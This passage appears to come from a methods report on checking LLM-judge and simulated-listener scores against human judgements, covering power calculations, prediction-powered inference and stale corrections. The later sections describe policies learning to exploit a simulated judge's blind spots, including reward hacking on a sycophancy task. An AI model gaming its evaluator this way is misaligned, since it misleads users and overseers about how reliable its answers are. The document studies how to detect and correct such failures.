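The last checkpoint scores best with the simulated listener. False accepts have fallen by 26 points with the listener but by only 7 with people, a transfer gap of 19 points. People also accept fewer right answers than they did at the start, and an overall acceptance rate would not have separated this drop from the fall in false accepts. If each human figure comes from 350 judgements, the rise in people's false accepts from 30 to 33 per cent could easily be chance. But these human results would be very unlikely if false accepts had really fallen by 8 points, as they did with the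 listener between the last two checkpoints.

A developer would probably keep checkpoint 1 or 2. Some of the best-looking checkpoint's lead will be due to luck, so its final score should come from a new group of people.

Results for separate groups matter because an average can hide harm to a few people. In the tau-bench tests, for example, simulated customers predicted success rates less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. It is also worth testing readers with different levels of knowledge about the subject, since a listener instructed to know nothing represents only some readers. Participants should include careless and credulous readers, whom several of the studies of trained models screened out.

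### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose a developer hopes that training has cut false accepts from 40 to 30 per cent. The usual aim is 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the improvement is real. The number of judgements needed for each version is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² = 353.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. About 350 judgements of wrong answers per version are therefore enough. If half of the policy's answers are wrong, the developer needs about 700 answers per version, and can use the other half to check whether people still accept right answers.

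The human test of LACIE included only about 40 wrong answers per version. That was enough to detect a fall of 35 percentage points, but a test of that size would detect a fall from 40 to 30 per cent only about 15 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that judgements are independent. In practice each participant judges many answers, and a trusting person tends to accept more of them than a sceptical one. This increases the required number of judgements by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of judgements per person and *r* is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each version needs about 680 judgements from 34 or 35 people. With a correlation of 0.1, it needs just over 1,000 judgements from 51 people. The same problem arises if many people judge the same few answers, because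 the result may then depend on which answers were chosen.

The correlation can help if the same people judge both versions, because their general level of trust affects both results and largely cancels out in the comparison. Wang and Hu used a simple statistical model to calculate this effect for the subject differences in the trivia game. The number of clear differences rose from 10 with independent judgements to 14 with a correlation of 0.3.

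Detecting whether an improvement is 10 points larger in one group than in another takes about 2,800 independent judgements, four times as many as the main comparison. A developer who looks at dozens of groups will also find some differences by chance, so it is better to choose a few groups in advance.

Developers can afford to collect this many human judgements of short answers. At the rate Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paid, two sets of 680 judgements would cost about $113. Long conversations and expert reviews cost far more, so developers have a reason to use simulated judgements for part of that work.

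### Heuristic checks and statistical calibration

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of justifying the use of simulated responses. With a heuristic check, researchers show that simulated and human responses are similar in one setting, then treat them as interchangeable in a related one. The evidence can be effects in the same direction, a high correlation, similar distributions, or raters who can't tell the two apart. With statistical calibration, researchers assume the simulator may be wrong, so they collect human responses for part of the study, use them to estimate the simulator's error, and correct the result.

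Hullman and colleagues argue that heuristic checks can support exploration but not a firm conclusion about people. A developer with 200 possible phrasings could use a simulator that has passed such checks to pick the ten most promising. The developer would still need evidence from people to claim that they would accept fewer wrong answers with one of the ten.

Errors that cancel out on average can still distort a comparison. Suppose a simulator's acceptance rate is 10 points too low for confident answers and 10 points too high for hedged ones. Its average error is zero, but it underestimates the difference in acceptance between the two by 20 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels with 90 per cent accuracy biased the estimated effect by roughly 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

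Researchers can waste effort on effects that don't exist even when they use simulated participants only for exploration. In a large replication that Hullman and colleagues discuss, simulated participants produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people.

Replacing people with simulated judges, without any correction, would be valid only if the model's training data didn't include the situations the researcher wants to study and the model's errors were unrelated to anything the analysis compares. The first condition is hard to check because the developers of the largest commercial models don't usually publish their training data. Confirming the second would take so much human data that few judgments would be left to simulate.

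An LLM judge can agree closely with people and still produce misleading results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which two conditions were equally good but the judge was biased. With ratings on a scale, the risk of a false positive (finding a difference that wasn't there) was greatest when agreement between the judge and people was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because systematic bias looks more like a real effect when the judge makes little random error. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but an agreement of 0.81 still gave a false positive about 37 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

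Bias can also hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses artificial data, new instructions for an AI job-interview coach improved its written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the judge was biased towards longer text. The judge's raw scores put the new version 0.08 points behind the old one. After a correction based on people's ratings of 15 items per version, the new version was 1.43 points ahead (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 2.32).

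Calibration supports conclusions about people, but only for the population and kinds of answers that the human sample represents. It usually corrects an average rather than individual verdicts, so a developer can use it to estimate how many wrong answers people accept at one checkpoint, but not to decide which of two answers to reward. Hullman and colleagues describe other methods that learn how the simulator's error varies from item to item and adjust each prediction. These could in principle improve a reward if the learned adjustment is accurate.

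### Correcting an average with a paired sample

Prediction-powered inference is the most widely used form of calibration. For any set of answers, the human acceptance rate equals the simulated rate plus the average difference between the verdicts (human minus simulated). The developer knows the simulated rate for the whole set and can estimate the average difference by having people also judge a random sample of the answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls these two parts the prediction mean and the residual mean.

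Suppose a simulated listener judges 10,000 wrong answers from one checkpoint and accepts 20 per cent. People judge a random sample of 400 such answers and accept 35 per cent, while the listener accepts 22 per cent of the same 400. The difference is 13 points, so the corrected estimate of human acceptance is 20 + 13 = 33 per cent. This is slightly below 35 per cent because the sample happened to contain a larger share of answers that the listener accepts.

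Without the correction, the listener's 20 per cent would be 13 points too low, even though its standard error would be only 0.4 points.

The correction isn't always more precise than the human judgements alone. Give each paired item a score of +1 if only the person accepts it, −1 if only the listener does, and 0 if they agree. These scores average 0.13, and their variance is the share of items on which the two disagree minus 0.13². If they disagree on 32 per cent of items, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

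√[(0.32 − 0.0169)/400 + (0.2 × 0.8)/10,000] = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The estimate from the 400 human judgements alone has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65/400), or 2.4 points, so adding 10,000 simulated judgements has made it less precise. If the simulated and human judgements disagree on 15 per cent of items, the standard error of the corrected estimate falls to 1.9 points. If they disagree on about 24 per cent, it is the same as with the human judgements alone.

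*PPI++* (2023) avoids most of the loss by giving the simulated judgements a weight, λ. The estimate becomes 35 + λ × (20 − 22). A weight of 1 gives the corrected estimate of 33 per cent, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulated judgements. The method uses the weight that minimises the variance. This weight is about 0.27 in the example with 32 per cent disagreement and 0.75 in the one with 15 per cent.

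| Disagreement | Standard error, people alone | Simple correction | Tuned weight | Human judgements the tuned estimate is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% of items | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 424 |
| 15% of items | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 708 |

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the tuned estimate can be worse than using the human data alone when the sample is small, because the method estimates the weight from the same human data. The original work's claim that the estimate is never worse holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between human and simulated responses exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human responses. This threshold is 0.05 with 400 responses and 0.19 with 30.

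Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge and people, and considers simulated scores not worth using below 0.2. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.45 when disagreement is 15 per cent and 0.06 when it is 32 per cent. People must label a random sample of the answers, and the developer must not use that sample to improve the judge. Song and colleagues found that using the same data to train a predictor and to correct it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

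Current simulators of human decisions seem nearer the bad case. Hullman and colleagues report a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for how many human judgements a test needs when simulated ones are also available. To match the precision of 350 human judgements per version, a developer with 10,000 simulated judgements would need about 196 human ones if the squared correlation between simulated and human judgements is 0.45, but about 330 if it is 0.06.

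Human judgements are most useful where the simulator is least accurate. In one study that Kim cites, agreement between experts and language models on different aspects of empathic communication ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. In an example with two equally common types of item and squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3, the best plan uses 33 human ratings for the easier type and 61 for the harder one. The total of 94 is only slightly below the roughly 101 that an even split would need. Separating the types helps more by showing the developer where the simulator fails.

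### Why the correction expires

The correction measures the simulator's error on answers from one version of the policy, and it may no longer hold once training changes those answers. Suppose training continues from the checkpoint in the example, where people accept about 33 per cent of wrong answers and the simulated listener accepts 20 per cent. The policy learns wording that the simulated listener rejects but people still find convincing, so the simulated rate falls to 10 per cent while the human rate stays the same. Adding the old 13-point correction gives an estimate of 23 per cent, so the developer reports a 10-point improvement even though people accept wrong answers as often as before.

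Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme error when a language model graded two others on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of the grader's error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The grader was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's, so one set of error rates didn't fit both models.

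Correction with human labels for each model's own answers rightly put Gemma ahead of Qwen. But the estimated lead was 14.9 points, with a confidence interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that didn't include the true difference. Each version therefore needs a new correction, though even that can't make up for a very poor judge. Two checkpoints from the same training run usually differ less than Gemma and Qwen do, so an old correction may remain usable for a while, but only new human judgements can show whether it still works.

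Reward models go out of date in the same way. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) showed that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers gives inconsistent estimates once training changes the policy. Retraining the reward model at intervals, with more weight on old answers that the new policy is likely to give, improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method reuses existing human comparisons, but it can't add information about kinds of answers missing from them.

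Answers that exploit a blind spot in the simulated judge may also be too rare at first to appear in a random sample of current answers collected for new labels, and further training can then make them common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) tested this with clinical notes and with a task designed to encourage sycophancy. Recalibrating the judge on the current model's answers left the reward hacking in place, while labelling answers drawn from a distribution chosen to cover the rare errors reduced it.

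A developer can have people judge two samples of answers. A random sample provides an estimate of how people respond to the current policy, while a sample of the answers with the highest simulated scores shows what training is about to encourage. Combining the two samples would bias the estimate unless the developer knows each answer's chance of selection and weights it accordingly.

### Outcomes that arrive later

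Some harm appears only after the conversation ends, such as the harm from a false booking confirmation. Zhou and colleagues surveyed participants straight after each task and asked about using the agent again, which measured their intention rather than a later decision. A larger sample or a statistical correction would not fix this, because the human ratings themselves don't reflect the harm.

When the correct answers are known, researchers can reveal them at the end of the session and ask people for their ratings again. A large drop means that people's approval of the policy depended on not knowing whether it was right. Researchers can then run a later round with the same system to measure whether people rely on it less. This matters because early confident errors appeared to impair people's decisions for many rounds in the 2024 experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues.

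Measuring effects on habits and trust requires a longer study in which each person uses only one version of the policy, because experience with one version affects how people treat another. The results must also include people who stop using the system. Suppose 30 of 100 users give up after bad advice and the other 70 rate the system 6 out of 7. If those who left would have rated it 2, the true average is 4.8, but a survey of the remaining users would give an average of 6.

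Some serious outcomes are rare, so measuring them requires a large sample. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per cent in the share of people who suffer some harm takes about 2,300 people per version. The results may also arrive weeks after further training has replaced the policy that was tested. One solution is to keep an earlier checkpoint in use with a fixed group of people while training continues, and to repeat the short tests on each new version.
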